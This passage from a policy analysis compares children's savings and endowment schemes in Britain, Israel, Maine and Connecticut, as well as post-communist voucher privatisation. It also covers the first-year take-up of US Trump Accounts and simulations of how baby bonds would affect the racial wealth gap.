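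The state has the information to find most of the owners of lost accounts. The Share Foundation proposed that providers trace them by their National Insurance numbers, through employers, benefit claims or student loans. A Treasury minister rejected the plan as "complex" and likely to need "significant resources", Lewis reports. HMRC instead runs a free online search, writes to 21-year-olds, and mentions the accounts in letters to teenagers. In June 2026 the Treasury set up a taskforce with the providers, and in September the financial regulator, the FCA, announced a review of lost accounts and value for money. The FCA had also found companies charging customers £400 to locate an account that the customers could have traced for free.

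Some account holders know about the money but cannot withdraw it. The Ministry of Justice estimates that between 63,000 and 126,000 account holders will lack the mental capacity to manage their finances at 18. Their parents generally need a court order to withdraw anything, though many providers now release up to £5,000 without one, at their own legal risk. Any endowment that passes to the child at 18 will raise the same problem, and the rules are much easier to settle before the accounts mature.

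Britain ran the largest trial so far of unrestricted capital for 18-year-olds, but there is no official record of how they have spent the money. The government told the National Audit Office in 2023 that it had no plans for another evaluation.

### Israel's Saving for Every Child

Since January 2017, Israel's National Insurance Institute, which runs the country's social security, has put 50 shekels a month (about $15), adjusted for inflation, into an account for every child under 18. Parents can double this with money from their child allowance. The state pays the management fees until the child is 21, exempts the gains from tax, and adds small bonuses at certain ages, according to Haran Rosen, Kasir and colleagues (2025), in *Do Parents Save More for a Daughter or a Son?*. They describe access at 18 as unrestricted, but withdrawals before 21 need a parent's permission, according to the guide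 from Shemesh Home.

Coverage is complete because nobody has to apply. By January 2020 the programme included about 2.35 million children. Parents do have to choose between a bank deposit and a provident fund, an investment fund that offers tracks with different levels of risk. Israel Hayom's *Your kids piggy bank just got a makeover* (2025) puts the share who make an active choice at a steady 60%. They generally decide within six months of the birth and rarely change the choice later, so that early decision can determine the returns for 18 years.

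A yearly deposit D that earns a return r for t years grows to

W = D × [(1 + r)^t − 1] / r

At the 2025 rate of 57 shekels a month, D is 684 shekels. Suppose that a bank deposit earns 1% a year after inflation and a fund invested mainly in shares earns 5%. Both rates are assumptions, and the second is far less certain than the first. Leaving out the bonuses, a child would have the following sums at 18, in today's shekels:

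| | Bank deposit | Share fund |
|---|---|---|
| State deposits only | 13,400 | 19,200 |
| State deposits and the parents' match | 26,800 | 38,500 |

The best-placed child ends up with nearly three times as much as the worst-placed one, although the state deposits the same amount for both. Parents with more education and money were more likely to add the matching deposit and to choose a fund with a high share of equities, while families in poorer groups more often left the decision to the state. The original default for most children was a low-risk fund, so children whose parents did nothing had lower expected returns as well as smaller deposits.

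*Israel's Universal Savings for Children Program Will Only Increase Inequality* (Avishar, Gazit and Frenkel, 2019) reported a warning from the Taub Center, a social policy institute in Jerusalem, that the programme would increase inequality. Whether it does depends on what one compares. The gap in shekels may well widen, because better-off children will leave the programme with more money than poorer ones. But the state's deposit is worth proportionally more to a family with no savings, and the match is not extra wealth in the same sense, because parents give up part of their monthly allowance to pay for it. The state's extra help to better-off families is a larger tax exemption and free management of a larger balance. A poor family that needs the allowance for food is probably right not to lock it away, even though its child then appears to fall behind.

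Haran Rosen and colleagues also found that parents' extra deposits differed between sons and daughters in two religious and ethnic minorities, with no meaningful difference in the rest of the population. Among the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews), where men concentrate on religious study and women often earn the family's income, the rate of extra saving was 7% higher for girls. Among Arab citizens, where men are usually the main earners, it was 5% lower for girls. These small differences suggest that parents save more for the children they expect to become earners, and that a matched account amplifies any preference parents already have.

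In 2025 Israel made a high-risk provident fund the default for new deposits when parents make no choice. This includes deposits for younger siblings that would previously have gone to a bank because the firstborn's did. Existing bank savings stay where they are. The new default should remove much of the gap in expected returns for babies, who have 18 years to recover from a crash, but the case for it is weaker for teenagers. Britain once required its standard accounts to shift towards safer investments from age 13, but dropped the rule in 2017. The first Israelis with a full 18 years of deposits will reach adulthood in 2035, so nobody yet knows how large the final differences will be.

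### Maine's Alfond grant

Maine offers the clearest comparison between applying for an account and getting one automatically, because families there have received the same grant both ways. From 2009, a foundation set up by Harold Alfond offered $500 towards college to every baby in Maine whose parents opened an account in the state's 529 plan before the child's first birthday.

About 40% of families enrolled, even though the grant cost them nothing and hospitals and state agencies promoted it. Families with more education and investing experience were the most likely to enrol, so a grant meant for all newborns went disproportionately to children who already had better prospects. In 2014 the foundation dropped the application and made the grant automatic for all babies born as Maine residents, starting with those born in 2013, which raised coverage to almost 100%. The foundation invests the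 money and pays it to a college or training programme when the student enrols.

The rise in take-up from 40% to nearly everyone was not measured in a randomised experiment, but no other explanation is plausible for a jump that large in a single year. The change also cost the foundation more, because low take-up had kept the old programme cheap. Grants for about 12,500 births a year come to roughly $6 million.

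As in Britain, automatic enrolment does not guarantee that the money is used. Students lose the grant if they don't claim it before turning 28. At a real return of 5%, it would be worth about $1,200 when the student turns 18, which would help pay for books or a training course but cover little of a degree. The first statewide cohort reaches 18 in 2027, and the first automatically enrolled cohort in 2031.

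### Connecticut's baby bonds

In 2021 Connecticut became the first American state to pass a baby bond law. Its programme covers every baby born since 1 July 2023 whose birth HUSKY paid for. HUSKY is the state's version of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. Parents do not apply. The state sets aside $3,200 for each child and invests it in a single pool under the state treasurer. Between the ages of 18 and 30 the beneficiary can use the money for education or job training, a home in Connecticut, a business there, or retirement savings. To claim it, they must still live in the state and have completed a course in managing money.

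About 15,000 babies a year qualify, over a third of all births in the state. At that rate, the total would reach around 50,000 by the end of 2026. The programme costs about $48 million a year. The treasurer's office has projected that a child's share will be worth between $11,000 and $24,000, depending on when they claim it. Those figures imply growth of about 7% a year before inflation. At a real return of 5%, the $3,200 would grow to $7,700 in today's money by age 18 and $13,800 by age 30.

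Medicaid records allow the programme to target poorer children without asking anyone to fill in a form, and a common pool gives all children of the same age the same return. Both features avoid problems that Britain and Israel had. But the rules are crude in other ways. A family's circumstances are assessed only once, so a child whose parents lose their jobs a year after the birth gets nothing, while a medical student's baby may get the full amount. A young adult who moves to New York for work also loses access unless they return before the deadline.

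A dispute over funding delayed Connecticut's baby bonds programme by two years and almost ended it. The 2021 law was meant to cover children born from that July, funded by up to $600 million of borrowing over 12 years. Governor Ned Lamont's administration objected to the borrowing, and the state did not issue the bonds. In 2023 the state agreed to use $381 million from an existing reserve instead, enough for about 12 years of births. Children born during the two-year delay were left out.

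### Voucher privatisation in Russia and Czechoslovakia

The children's accounts invest small sums in companies that already have private owners. After the fall of communism, by contrast, governments had entire industries to dispose of, and their populations had almost no savings to buy them with. Several governments gave much of the property away. For a short time, this created capital ownership on a scale that no endowment programme has approached.

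In Czechoslovakia, any adult citizen could buy a book of vouchers for about 1,000 crowns, roughly a week's wages. The book contained 1,000 points to bid for shares in state companies. The government set prices in points, collected the bids, and raised or lowered the prices over several rounds until it had sold most of the shares. The first wave took place in 1992, and the second took place in the Czech Republic in 1993–94, after the country had split. About six million Czechs took part in each wave, more than three-quarters of adults.

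Interest had been weak until private investment funds began to advertise. The best known, Harvard Capital and Consulting, had no connection with Harvard University. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised people ten times the price of their voucher book if they handed over their points for a year and a day. Funds collected about 70% of the points in the first wave and nearly two-thirds in the second. Most citizens therefore became small shareholders in funds, whose managers controlled the shares in the companies.

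The law gave those small shareholders very little protection. Funds disclosed little, investors in many of them could not redeem their shares for the value of the underlying assets, and a buyer who took control of a company did not at first have to offer to buy the other shareholders' shares. A manager could sell a company's property cheaply to a business he owned and leave the fund's investors with the loss. Czechs called this "tunnelling". Several of the largest funds belonged to banks in which the state was still the main shareholder. These banks also lent to companies their funds partly owned, so they had reasons to keep bad managers in place. Kožený moved to the Bahamas, and many of Harvard's investors lost most of what their points had bought. A Czech securities commission opened only in 1998, after much of the damage had been done.

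From October 1992, Russia gave every citizen, including children, a voucher with a face value of 10,000 roubles for a fee of 25 roubles. Nearly all of the 148 million people entitled to a voucher collected it. They could exchange it for shares in a company at auction, put it into a fund, or sell it. Many sold at once because inflation was destroying their wages and savings. For most of the programme, a voucher sold for between about $4 and $20. Even at $20 each, all the vouchers together were worth only about $3 billion.

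Ordinary citizens were also bidding for only a minority of the shares. To win the support of managers and workers, the government let them buy a majority of their own company on easy terms before the auctions, and most firms chose this option. By 1994, insiders held about two-thirds of the typical privatised company. Managers then bought shares from their workers, sometimes by threatening to dismiss those who refused. Some of the hundreds of funds that had collected vouchers disappeared. In companies where outsiders did hold shares, controlling owners could issue new shares to themselves or sell the company's oil below the market price to their own trading firms.

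The largest Russian fortunes came from the "loans for shares" deals of 1995–96, in which the state pledged large stakes in its best oil and metal companies to a few banks in return for credit, and did not repay. Vouchers are therefore not solely to blame for the oligarchs, but they had failed to create a group of shareholders powerful enough to resist the deals.

These histories show that widely distributed capital can end up in a few hands, not that it always does, as is sometimes claimed. A Russian in 1993 had to judge a single company without reliable accounts, in a collapsing economy, and sell in a market where prices were far below any reasonable estimate of value. A child with a fund that holds shares in thousands of listed companies does not need to choose among them, loses little if one company's managers steal, and can sell at a price that professional investors also pay. Courts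 and regulators in Britain or the United States make outright looting of such a fund much harder. The Czech disaster in particular was a failure of company law. The children's accounts use similar intermediaries under stricter rules, and have suffered from high fees rather than theft.

Two risks remain even under good law. The first is that people who urgently need cash will sell to wealthier people. Even though the sellers get a fair price, ownership could be nearly as concentrated as before within a few years. Only limits on selling prevent this, and they have the drawback for owners described earlier. The second risk is the separation of ownership from control. Citizens who own shares through a fund depend on its managers to vote the shares and monitor the companies, but these citizens rarely have the time or incentive to monitor the managers. The danger is greatest when a fund holds large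 stakes in a few private companies whose shares have no market price, because outsiders then find it hard to tell whether the assets are still there.

### Defaults at both ends, and who keeps paying

Maine's experience leaves little doubt that automatic enrolment works at the start of an account's life. But Britain's default ended at 18, when account holders had to find their accounts themselves, even though the state had been able to enrol them as babies without their parents' help. An automatic payment at 18, into a bank account linked to a tax or social security number, would solve most of this problem. The government would need to keep one register of owners from birth, which is easier with a single public pool than with the 74 providers Britain had in 2011. A single pool would also equalise returns, but families would lose the right to choose where the money is invested, and politicians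 would have a large fund they could interfere with.

A child can lose more from a default account that barely keeps up with prices than from a slightly smaller state contribution. In the Israeli example, moving from the bank to the share fund adds 5,800 shekels, as much as increasing the deposits by 43% and keeping them in the bank. The default investment and the cap on fees are therefore among the most important design decisions for small accounts that nobody will look at for 18 years.

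Endowments are harder to sustain politically because they cost money at once and produce their first visible benefit almost two decades later. When Britain's coalition government stopped the payments, the oldest child in the scheme was eight, so no young adult had received anything and few voters stood to lose money they were counting on. Regular payments gain defenders much faster, and Israel attached its deposits to a child allowance that families already received. Maine's grant depends on a private foundation rather than the legislature.

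Capital that people already own in their own name has proved much safer than capital a government has promised them. In Britain, governments have left the existing accounts alone because each one belongs to a named child. In Slovakia, after the separation from the Czechs, a new government cancelled the second wave in 1995 and gave voucher holders bonds in place of the shares they had registered to buy. Connecticut has the most deliberate protection, since it set aside the money for about 12 years of births in advance, but a later legislature could still close the programme to new children or try to take back the reserve.

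## Trump Accounts in their first year

On 4 July 2026 the United States launched a children's account programme more than ten times the size of Britain's. By December nearly 70 million children had a Trump Account, but only about a quarter of the babies and toddlers entitled to a $1,000 federal deposit had received it. The Treasury can open an account without asking a child's parents, but it cannot deposit the $1,000 until a parent applies.

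### The rules

Congress created the accounts in the tax law that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025. They are a form of individual retirement account (IRA), a tax-deferred account for retirement savings. Any child with a Social Security number can have one if they will still be under 18 at the end of the year it opens. Only US citizens born from 2025 to 2028 qualify for the deposit. The Treasury Department and the IRS (the federal tax authority) explain in their proposed rules that the account and the deposit come from separate sections of the law. Someone must apply for the deposit on the child's behalf.

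Anyone can add money to an account, within limits described in *Understanding Trump Accounts* (McDermott, 2026), from the Congressional Research Service. Relatives, friends and employers can together contribute $5,000 a year for each child, a cap that rises with inflation after 2027. Up to $2,500 of that can come tax-free from a parent's employer. Gifts from governments and charities do not count towards the cap, but the donor must give the same amount to every child in a group defined by place or year of birth.

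Until the year the child turns 18, contributions must go into index funds, which track a whole market instead of picking companies. The funds can hold only US shares and charge no more than 0.1% a year, according to Almazora (2026), in *Treasury sets auto-enrollment rules for Trump Accounts*. If shares earn 5% a year after inflation, a 0.1% fee takes less than 2% of a deposit's final value over 18 years, compared with 23% for the fee common in Britain. But the money stays entirely in shares until the restrictions end, so a crash shortly before then would affect the whole balance.

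The restrictions end at the start of the calendar year in which the child turns 18. In an IRS example, a child born on 1 October 2025 is free of them from 1 January 2043, at age 17. Ordinary IRA rules then apply. The owner can leave the money invested or withdraw it for any purpose, but withdrawals before age 59½ usually incur an extra 10% tax. Exceptions include higher education, up to $10,000 towards a first home, and up to $1,000 a year for emergencies. Starting a business is not an exception, although some news reports have listed it as a permitted use.

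The accounts postpone most of the tax rather than eliminate it, although Trump has described them as "tax-free", as *60 Million Children Have Been Automatically Enrolled in Trump Accounts* (Greene, 2026) reports. Money that relatives contribute from their own taxed income is not taxed again on withdrawal, but the federal deposit, gifts from charities and employers, and all investment growth are taxed as income. For example, a young adult in the 12% tax bracket might have only the federal deposit, now worth $2,400, and withdraw it for something outside the list of exceptions. They would owe the federal government 22%, or about $530.

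### Sign-ups and deposits

At first every family had to apply, with a one-page form or online. By 31 March, parents had signed up more than 4 million children on their tax returns, over 1 million of them for the deposit, according to the IRS's *4 million children have been signed up for Trump Accounts* (2026). By mid-June the totals were 6 million and 1.4 million. InvestmentNews' *Trump Accounts surpass 6 million signups* (2026) says the 1.4 million are 39% of the children eligible for the deposit, which is too high, apparently because it divides by one year's births, about 3.6 million. By June, children born over almost 18 months were eligible.

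The table below instead divides each count by all births since January 2025, assuming 300,000 a month. The July count comes from *Trump Accounts draw 6.5 million sign-ups* (Balingit, 2026). For October, *Nearly 70 million kids now have a Trump Account* (Tronco, 2026) reports $1.3 billion in federal deposits, enough for 1.3 million children. The newest count is from the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *Millions Aren’t Claiming Their Kids’ Trump Accounts* (2026).

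| Date in 2026 | Children counted | Births since January 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 1.0 million signed up for the deposit | 4.5 million | 22% |
| Mid-June | 1.4 million signed up | 5.3 million | 27% |
| 22 July | 1.5 million signed up | 5.6 million | 27% |
| Early October | 1.3 million paid | 6.4 million | 20% |
| Early December | 1.7 million paid | 6.9 million | 25% |

Some of the drop between July and October must be due to slow payment, since the first three rows count applications and the last two count deposits. Even so, take-up of the deposit has not improved since June. About 1.6 million more children had become eligible by early December, but the count in the table rose by only 300,000, and roughly 5 million children still have not received the money.

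Take-up of the accounts was lower still. By the end of July the Treasury had processed 5.6 million electronic forms, while 73.4 million children were eligible, and officials estimated that voluntary sign-up would stall at around 50%. They had earlier ruled out automatic enrolment because privacy law restricts what the government can do with tax records, according to the accounting firm RSM. Temporary regulations in September avoided this problem by using a single trust, which invests all the children's money together but keeps a separate account for each child. The trustee can therefore trade without handling individual tax data. On 1 October the Treasury opened more than 60 million accounts, adding to the roughly 10 million that families had opened.

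Charities and governments can pay into these automatic accounts straight away, even before parents know the accounts exist. Relatives and employers cannot contribute until a parent or guardian claims the account through an app or website and proves their identity. The family must also apply for the $1,000 deposit. GiftLaw's *JCT Explains Trump Account Contributions* (2026) notes that the law lets the Treasury Secretary open an account on a child's behalf, but Almazora reports that the Treasury cannot apply for the deposit on a family's behalf.

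Parents claimed just 164,000 of the automatic accounts, less than 0.3%, in the first week (Tiarsmith, 2026, *Trump Says Musk Is Giving SpaceX Stock To Millions Of Kids*). They claimed nearly a million accounts over the Thanksgiving weekend, after SpaceX announced a gift of shares (Primack, 2026, *Trump Accounts are catching on, but slowly*). Together, these counts equal about 2% of the automatic accounts, but the true share is probably higher because they omit the seven weeks in between.

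Families who have not applied can still do so until 31 December of the year the child turns 17, according to the tax publisher Spidell's *Trump account proposed regulations issued* (2026). But the deposit is $1,000 whenever they apply, so waiting reduces what it will be worth later. With a 5% real return and 2% inflation, a deposit claimed when the child is 10 would be worth about $1,200 in today's money when the child turns 18, half as much as one claimed at birth.

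Primack says the numbers are low because many parents have not heard of the accounts, Trump's name puts some of them off, and claiming requires many steps and sensitive information. Lack of awareness is only part of the explanation. In a September survey by the non-profit Commonwealth, 65% of parents whose children qualified for the deposit knew about the accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Accounts* (2026). If only a quarter of eligible children have received the deposit, most parents who know about the accounts have probably not claimed it.

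One New Jersey couple whom Balingit interviewed encountered two of these obstacles. They worried that the accounts were a publicity stunt for the president, but applied to get the $1,000. The application failed at first, and the father spent an hour on the helpline before the account became active. Their baby daughter already had a college savings plan and a brokerage account. Parents with less time or less experience of financial paperwork are more likely to give up, and their children are less likely to have other savings.

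Take-up may well rise in early 2027, when most of the big tax-filing services will offer the accounts. It is unlikely to become universal while parents have to apply. Congress could make the deposits automatic, as they were in Oklahoma, but that would cost $3.6 billion a year, about four times the cost when a quarter of families claim.

### Enrolment by income

The Treasury has published one figure on the incomes of families who signed up. In June, 86% of accounts belonged to families earning less than $200,000 a year. The House Ways and Means Committee's *Big, Beautiful Success Story* (2026), a press release from the Republican majority, cites this as proof that the programme is "reaching the families who need it most". The figure does not prove this, because it would be the same if every one of those families earned $150,000.

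InvestmentNews compares the 86% with its estimate that about 95% of all households with children earn less than $200,000. On those numbers, families earning more than that had 14% of the accounts but made up only 5% of families with children, so they were about three times as likely as other families to sign up. However, the 95% looks too high. In recent Census Bureau statistics, about one American household in seven has an income above $200,000, and households with children are not poorer than average. If one in seven is also right for families with children, the early sign-ups were not skewed towards high earners.

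This evidence is therefore too weak to show whether poorer families are missing out. A breakdown of claims by families earning below $50,000 would be far more useful. In Maine and Oklahoma, better-educated parents were the most likely to open accounts voluntarily, which suggests that the breakdown would show a gap. Automatic enrolment has closed any gap in account ownership, but not in claims for the deposit.

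### What families add

Family contributions could create much larger differences than the deposit. Take two children who both receive the $1,000 at birth. One family adds nothing, and the other adds $5,000 at the end of each year for 18 years, raising the sum in line with inflation. With a 5% real return, the results in today's money are:

| | Deposit only | Deposit and $5,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
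| Total paid in by the family | $0 | $90,000 |
| Balance at 18 | $2,400 | $143,000 |
| Annual income at a 4% payout rate | $96 | $5,700 |

The second child ends up with 59 times as much. InvestmentNews reports that the brokerage firm Schwab projects such a child would have $191,000 at age 18, assuming 6% growth and no adjustment for inflation.

The programme is responsible for only part of the gap. The richer family contributed $90,000 of it and could have invested that money elsewhere. In Oklahoma, families who were already saving appear to have put less into other college savings after the state's deposit. The tax advantage is also modest, because the owner pays ordinary income tax on the growth, usually at a higher rate than long-term investment gains are taxed outside an IRA. Families saving for college may do better with a 529 plan. Trump Accounts will probably reflect much of the existing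 inequality in savings and add a little to it through tax relief.

Family money is a small part of the total so far. By late November, over 3 million relatives and friends had contributed more than $1 billion, according to a Treasury announcement carried by Newsroom America, *Friends and Family Contributions to Individual Trump Accounts Top $1 Billion* (2026). Total assets were over $9 billion, mostly from a single charitable gift. If each contributor gave to one child, about 4% of accounts received something. Families can contribute every year, but the federal deposit comes only once, and children born after 2028 won't receive it unless Congress renews it. If families keep giving at the same rate, they will add around $2.5 billion a year, and their share of the money will grow as the accounts age.

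Employer contributions could widen the differences further, because they go only to children whose parents work for a participating company. More than 70 companies have promised to contribute, according to Tronco, and several large ones will match the $1,000. These contributions are also poor insurance against automation, since they stop along with the wages when a parent's job disappears.

The government greatly exaggerates how much the deposit can grow. The calculator on the official website projects that $1,000 will grow to $243,000 by age 55, Tronco reports. This requires shares to return more than 10% a year for 55 years, and the projection is not adjusted for inflation. At a 5% real return, the deposit would be worth about $14,600 in today's money.

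### The Dell gift

Michael and Susan Dell, whose wealth comes from the computer company Dell, have pledged $6.25 billion, more than three times what the federal government had paid in by December. Their gift provides $250 each for up to 25 million children aged 10 and under who were born too early for the federal deposit. To qualify, children must live in postal areas where the median household income is below $150,000. That limit is far above the national median of roughly $84,000, so most areas qualify and the main effect is to exclude rich neighbourhoods, although Primack describes the eligible areas as some of the country's poorest.

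By 7 October the Dells had delivered $2.6 billion to more than 10 million children, according to Tiarsmith. The remaining $3.65 billion seems to have arrived within days. Ehsan (2026) reports in *26 Million Trump Accounts and 8 Billion Dollars Later* that total assets rose from about $4.5 billion to $8 billion by 14 October, when 26 million accounts held money. That increase is close to the amount the Dells still owed.

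In late November, Michael Dell said that over 90% of the gift was still unclaimed. The money may still have been delivered, because it can be in a child's automatic account that no parent has claimed. The children have not lost anything yet, since the trust invests the money. The risk is that they never collect it as adults, as has happened in Britain, where hundreds of thousands of young adults have not collected their accounts.

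### The SpaceX and Musk pledges

On 25 November, SpaceX (2026) announced that it would give one newly issued share to "every currently active Trump Account". Elon Musk, its chief executive, will match the gift from his own holdings. In *Elon Musk vows SpaceX share for 'all kids in America every year'*, Lin (2026) calculates that two shares were worth about $255 at that day's closing price, which would bring the total to nearly $18 billion if all 70 million accounts receive them. SpaceX expects to transfer its shares in December, and Musk will transfer his in June 2027, when he becomes free to do so.

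The total depends on the meaning of "active", which SpaceX has not defined. If it covers only accounts that parents have opened or claimed, perhaps 11 million, the two gifts would be worth about $2.8 billion, less than a sixth of the headline figure. A strict reading of "currently" could also exclude families who claimed an account over Thanksgiving because of the announcement. SpaceX also warns that the plan depends on government and other approvals.

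SpaceX will fund its half of the gift by creating up to 70 million new shares instead of spending cash. This reduces every existing owner's stake by about 0.5%, so a 1% stake would become about 0.995%. Musk owns roughly 45% of the company, so he effectively pays for almost half of SpaceX's gift as well as all of his own. The gifts would give children about 1% of the company but leave its management unchanged, because their shares carry one vote each and Musk holds about 82% of the votes through shares that carry ten.

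The September regulations allow these donations as an exception to the index-fund rule. Families cannot sell donated shares for five years or until the child's restrictions end, whichever comes first. A child with only the Dell money and two SpaceX shares would have about half their account in one company. SpaceX shares fell by almost 13% between 16 October and 25 November, from $146 to $127.

Musk has said he will give every child another share each year but has not explained how. Gwynne Shotwell, the president of SpaceX, and her husband have separately pledged more than 2 million shares, starting with 11- to 17-year-olds in lower-income areas. All these gifts depend on what a few rich people choose to give, and the value of the share gifts also depends on one company's share price, so families cannot plan around them as they could around a legal entitlement.

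### Supporters and critics

Supporters argue that the accounts give every child a stake in the stock market, which until now has mainly benefited families with money to invest. Balingit reports that some also hope wider ownership will weaken the appeal of democratic socialism. The Treasury says the accounts "level the playing field" with children who have trust funds. A $1,000 deposit cannot do that, but it gives many children their first investment, at very low cost and without a means test.

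The accounts also give the federal government a way to put invested money in the name of nearly every American child, which it lacked in 2025. A future Congress, a state or a charity could use them to make much larger deposits or to give more to poorer children. The Dell gift has already shown that a donor can reach 25 million children in a few months. For anyone who wants a large endowment, this system may matter more than the first $1,000, which is less than 1% of the roughly $125,000 needed at birth to provide $12,000 a year from the age of 18.

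Critics on both left and right object to making parents apply. Madeline Brown of the Urban Institute, a centre-left research group, asked whether low-income families would sign up. Adam Michel of the libertarian Cato Institute predicted "a system used primarily by those best equipped to navigate it". Automatic enrolment would remove the need to apply, but it would not make the accounts easier to manage. Michel also warned that mixing taxed and untaxed money in one account will complicate withdrawals. This will be hardest for families who contribute their own money, because they will need records of what they paid in up to 18 years earlier.

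Other critics say that the money comes too late. Children are most likely to experience poverty and hunger in their first years, when they cannot withdraw the money, and the law that created the accounts also cut Medicaid and food assistance. For a poor family that loses help with food or medical bills, $2,400 in 18 years is little compensation. Congress could have funded both the accounts and the aid programs, so this objection applies more to the whole law than to the accounts. Supporters of baby bonds object that an equal deposit for every child does little to reduce wealth inequality. A larger federal bill from Democrats would pay the most to the poorest children.

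The accounts are permanent, but the $1,000 deposits will end after 2028 unless Congress extends them. The oldest recipients will be three at that point, whereas the oldest British recipients were eight when their government stopped its payments.

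## Simulations of baby bonds and wealth inequality

Supporters of baby bonds want a national programme that pays far more than the Trump Accounts do, with the most going to the poorest children. Senator Cory Booker introduced the main bill, the American Opportunity Accounts Act, in 2018 and reintroduced it three times by 2023, according to Brookings' *What are Trump accounts?* (2025). The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that the bill expired when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

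The United States has never run a national baby bond programme, so estimates of its effect on inequality come from simulations. Most of them measure the wealth gap between Black and white Americans, which Hamilton and Darity designed baby bonds to narrow, and their results vary widely. In one simulation, the ratio of median white to median Black wealth among young adults falls from 16 to 1.4. In another, a similar ratio for families falls only from 2.4 to 2.1.

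### The American Opportunity Accounts Act

Under the bill, the Treasury would deposit $1,000 for every child at birth and add up to $2,000 a year until the child turned 18. According to *Baby Bonds* (Mitchell and Szapiro, 2020), a report from the investment research firm Morningstar, children in families below the federal poverty line would get the full $2,000. The annual payment would fall to $1,500 at 125% of the poverty line and to $250 at 500%, and children in richer families would get nothing beyond the first deposit. The federal government would check income every year, not once as Connecticut does. All the amounts would rise with inflation.

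From age 18, the owner could spend the money on education, a home, or other investments that regulators accepted as likely to raise long-term wages or wealth. From age 59½, they could spend it on anything. The account would not reduce the owner's eligibility for federal student aid.

If B is the deposit at birth, d the payment at the end of each year and r the real return, the account is worth

W = B(1 + r)^18 + d × [((1 + r)^18 − 1) / r]

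For a child who stays below the poverty line throughout, the first deposit B is $1,000 and the yearly payment d is $2,000. At a real return of 3%, the first deposit grows to about $1,700 and the yearly payments to about $46,800, for a total of about $48,500. Mitchell and Szapiro count 17 yearly payments instead of 18 and get $46,500, close to the $46,000 that Booker's office projected. With no real return, they get $35,000.

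The 3% rate was optimistic at the time, because the money would go into special government bonds paying the same rate as 30-year Treasury debt, then about 1.4% before inflation. Even $48,500 would provide only $1,940 a year at a 4% payout rate, less than a sixth of the $12,000 a year used earlier as a benchmark for a basic income from capital.

The bill would cost about $650 billion over ten years, according to a Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget estimate cited by Brookings. That is about $65 billion a year, 18 times the cost of giving every newborn $1,000. Booker proposed higher taxes on capital gains, dividends and large estates, which the committee expected to raise $700 billion.

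### What the simulations did

The largest effect comes from a somewhat more generous plan. In *Universal Baby Bonds*, Zewde (2019) took Americans who were 18 to 25 in 2015 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, which follows the same families for decades, and looked up their families' wealth around the time they were born. Each would have received a single payment at birth, from $200 for the richest to $50,000 for the poorest. To scale the payments smoothly, Zewde converted family wealth w to log(w + √(w² + 1)), which behaves like an ordinary logarithm for large sums but also works for families with debts or no wealth. The plan would cost about $82 billion for each year's births. Adding the bonds and their growth to the young adults' wealth raises the median from $2,900 to about $57,800 for Black young adults and from $46,000 to about $79,200 for white young adults.

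Mitchell and Szapiro used the same survey to test the Act itself. They took people who were 18 to 25 at the start of 2017, applied the bill's payments to their families' recorded incomes for each year of childhood, and assumed a real return of 1%. The median account at 18 held $27,500 for Black children, $19,800 for Hispanic children and $7,100 for white children. They then added each account to the family's wealth in the year the child turned 18. The median Black family had 94% less wealth than the median white family without the accounts and 71% less with them. When the value of the family home was excluded, the accounts narrowed the gap from 91% to 25%. With home values included, a 3% return reduced the gap with accounts from 71% to 66%.

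Neither calculation allows for changes in behaviour. Both assume that parents save as much as they would have anyway, that colleges do not raise their fees, and that the young person has not yet spent anything.

The Center for American Progress' *Simulating How Progressive Proposals Affect the Racial Wealth Gap* looks much further ahead, but follows two imaginary couples instead of a sample of real people. Both couples are 25 in 2020, and one partner in each has a job. The white couple gets $200,000 in gifts and inheritances and the Black couple gets none. The white couple's savings earn 3% a year after inflation, and the Black couple's 2.5%. Baby bonds give the Black couple $79,170 at 25 and the white couple half as much. At 65, the white couple has $2.17 million with the bonds instead of $1.87 million, and the Black couple has almost $800,000 instead of $316,000.

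These gains are roughly what the grants would grow to if both couples invested every dollar for 40 years and inflation ran at 2%. The calculation therefore seems to assume that nobody spends the money, and its results appear to be in 2060 dollars, each worth less than half a 2020 dollar.

DYNASIM, the Urban Institute's model of how Americans' incomes and savings develop over their lives, lets people spend their accounts. Urban Institute's *Modeling the impact of a federal baby bonds program* assumes the Act started in 2024 and follows children born from 2024 to 2028. At 18, their accounts average $27,000 for Hispanic children, $26,000 for Black children and $18,000 for white children. In 2042–46, when these children reach 18, the program raises median family financial wealth from $300,000 to $310,000 for white families, from $126,000 to $148,000 for Black families, and from $125,000 to $165,000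 for Hispanic families. Axios' *Baby bonds program could reduce racial wealth gap in Atlanta, study says* (2024) reports increases of roughly 20% for Black families and 40% for Hispanic families, but these dollar amounts give 17% and 32%.

The effects on student debt are larger. The share of Hispanic women who borrow for college drops from 58% to 36%, and Black men's average borrowing by age 45 falls from $31,000 to $19,000. Home equity also rises among people who use the money to buy a home.

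It is uncertain whether baby bonds would narrow or widen wealth inequality in retirement. *Would Baby Bonds Reduce Racial Retirement Wealth Inequality?* (2023) describes two opposing effects. Poorer recipients may have to spend the money on immediate needs, which could widen inequality in old age. But larger payments to poorer children could weaken the processes that widen inequality over a lifetime.

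The table converts the main results into ratios of white to Black wealth. The figure for Mitchell and Szapiro includes home equity.

| Simulation | Whose wealth, and when | Use of the money | Ratio without and with baby bonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zewde | Young adults aged 18 to 25 | None yet | 15.9 and 1.4, at the median |
| Mitchell and Szapiro | Families when the child is 18 | None yet | About 17 and 3.4, at the median |
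| Urban Institute | Families in 2042–46 | College, homes and retirement | 2.4 and 2.1, at the median |
| Center for American Progress | Two imaginary couples at 65 | Apparently all invested | 5.9 and 2.7, meant to represent averages |

### Why the results differ

Much of the variation comes from how little wealth families have at the start. In 2019, the median Black household with children had $808 and the median white household with children had $63,838, according to *Childhood Wealth Inequality in the United States*. An account of $27,500 would make a family with $808 about 35 times as rich. DYNASIM projects that the median Black family will have $126,000 in financial wealth by the 2040s, and a similar account would add about a fifth to that. The two measures of wealth differ, but if Black families become that much richer without baby bonds, the policy will change the ratio much less.

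Ratios also make the policy look more effective than dollar gaps do. Zewde's ratio falls by 91%, but the dollar gap between the two medians only halves, from $43,100 to $21,300. The gap between the imaginary couples shrinks by 12%, from $1.56 million to $1.37 million, and the gap between the median white and Black families in DYNASIM shrinks by 7%. In *What Do We Know about Baby Bonds?*, Brown, Sawo and Biu reviewed three simulations for the Urban Institute and concluded that baby bonds reduced racial wealth inequities by more than half in all of them. That can be true of ratios even when most of the dollar gap remains.

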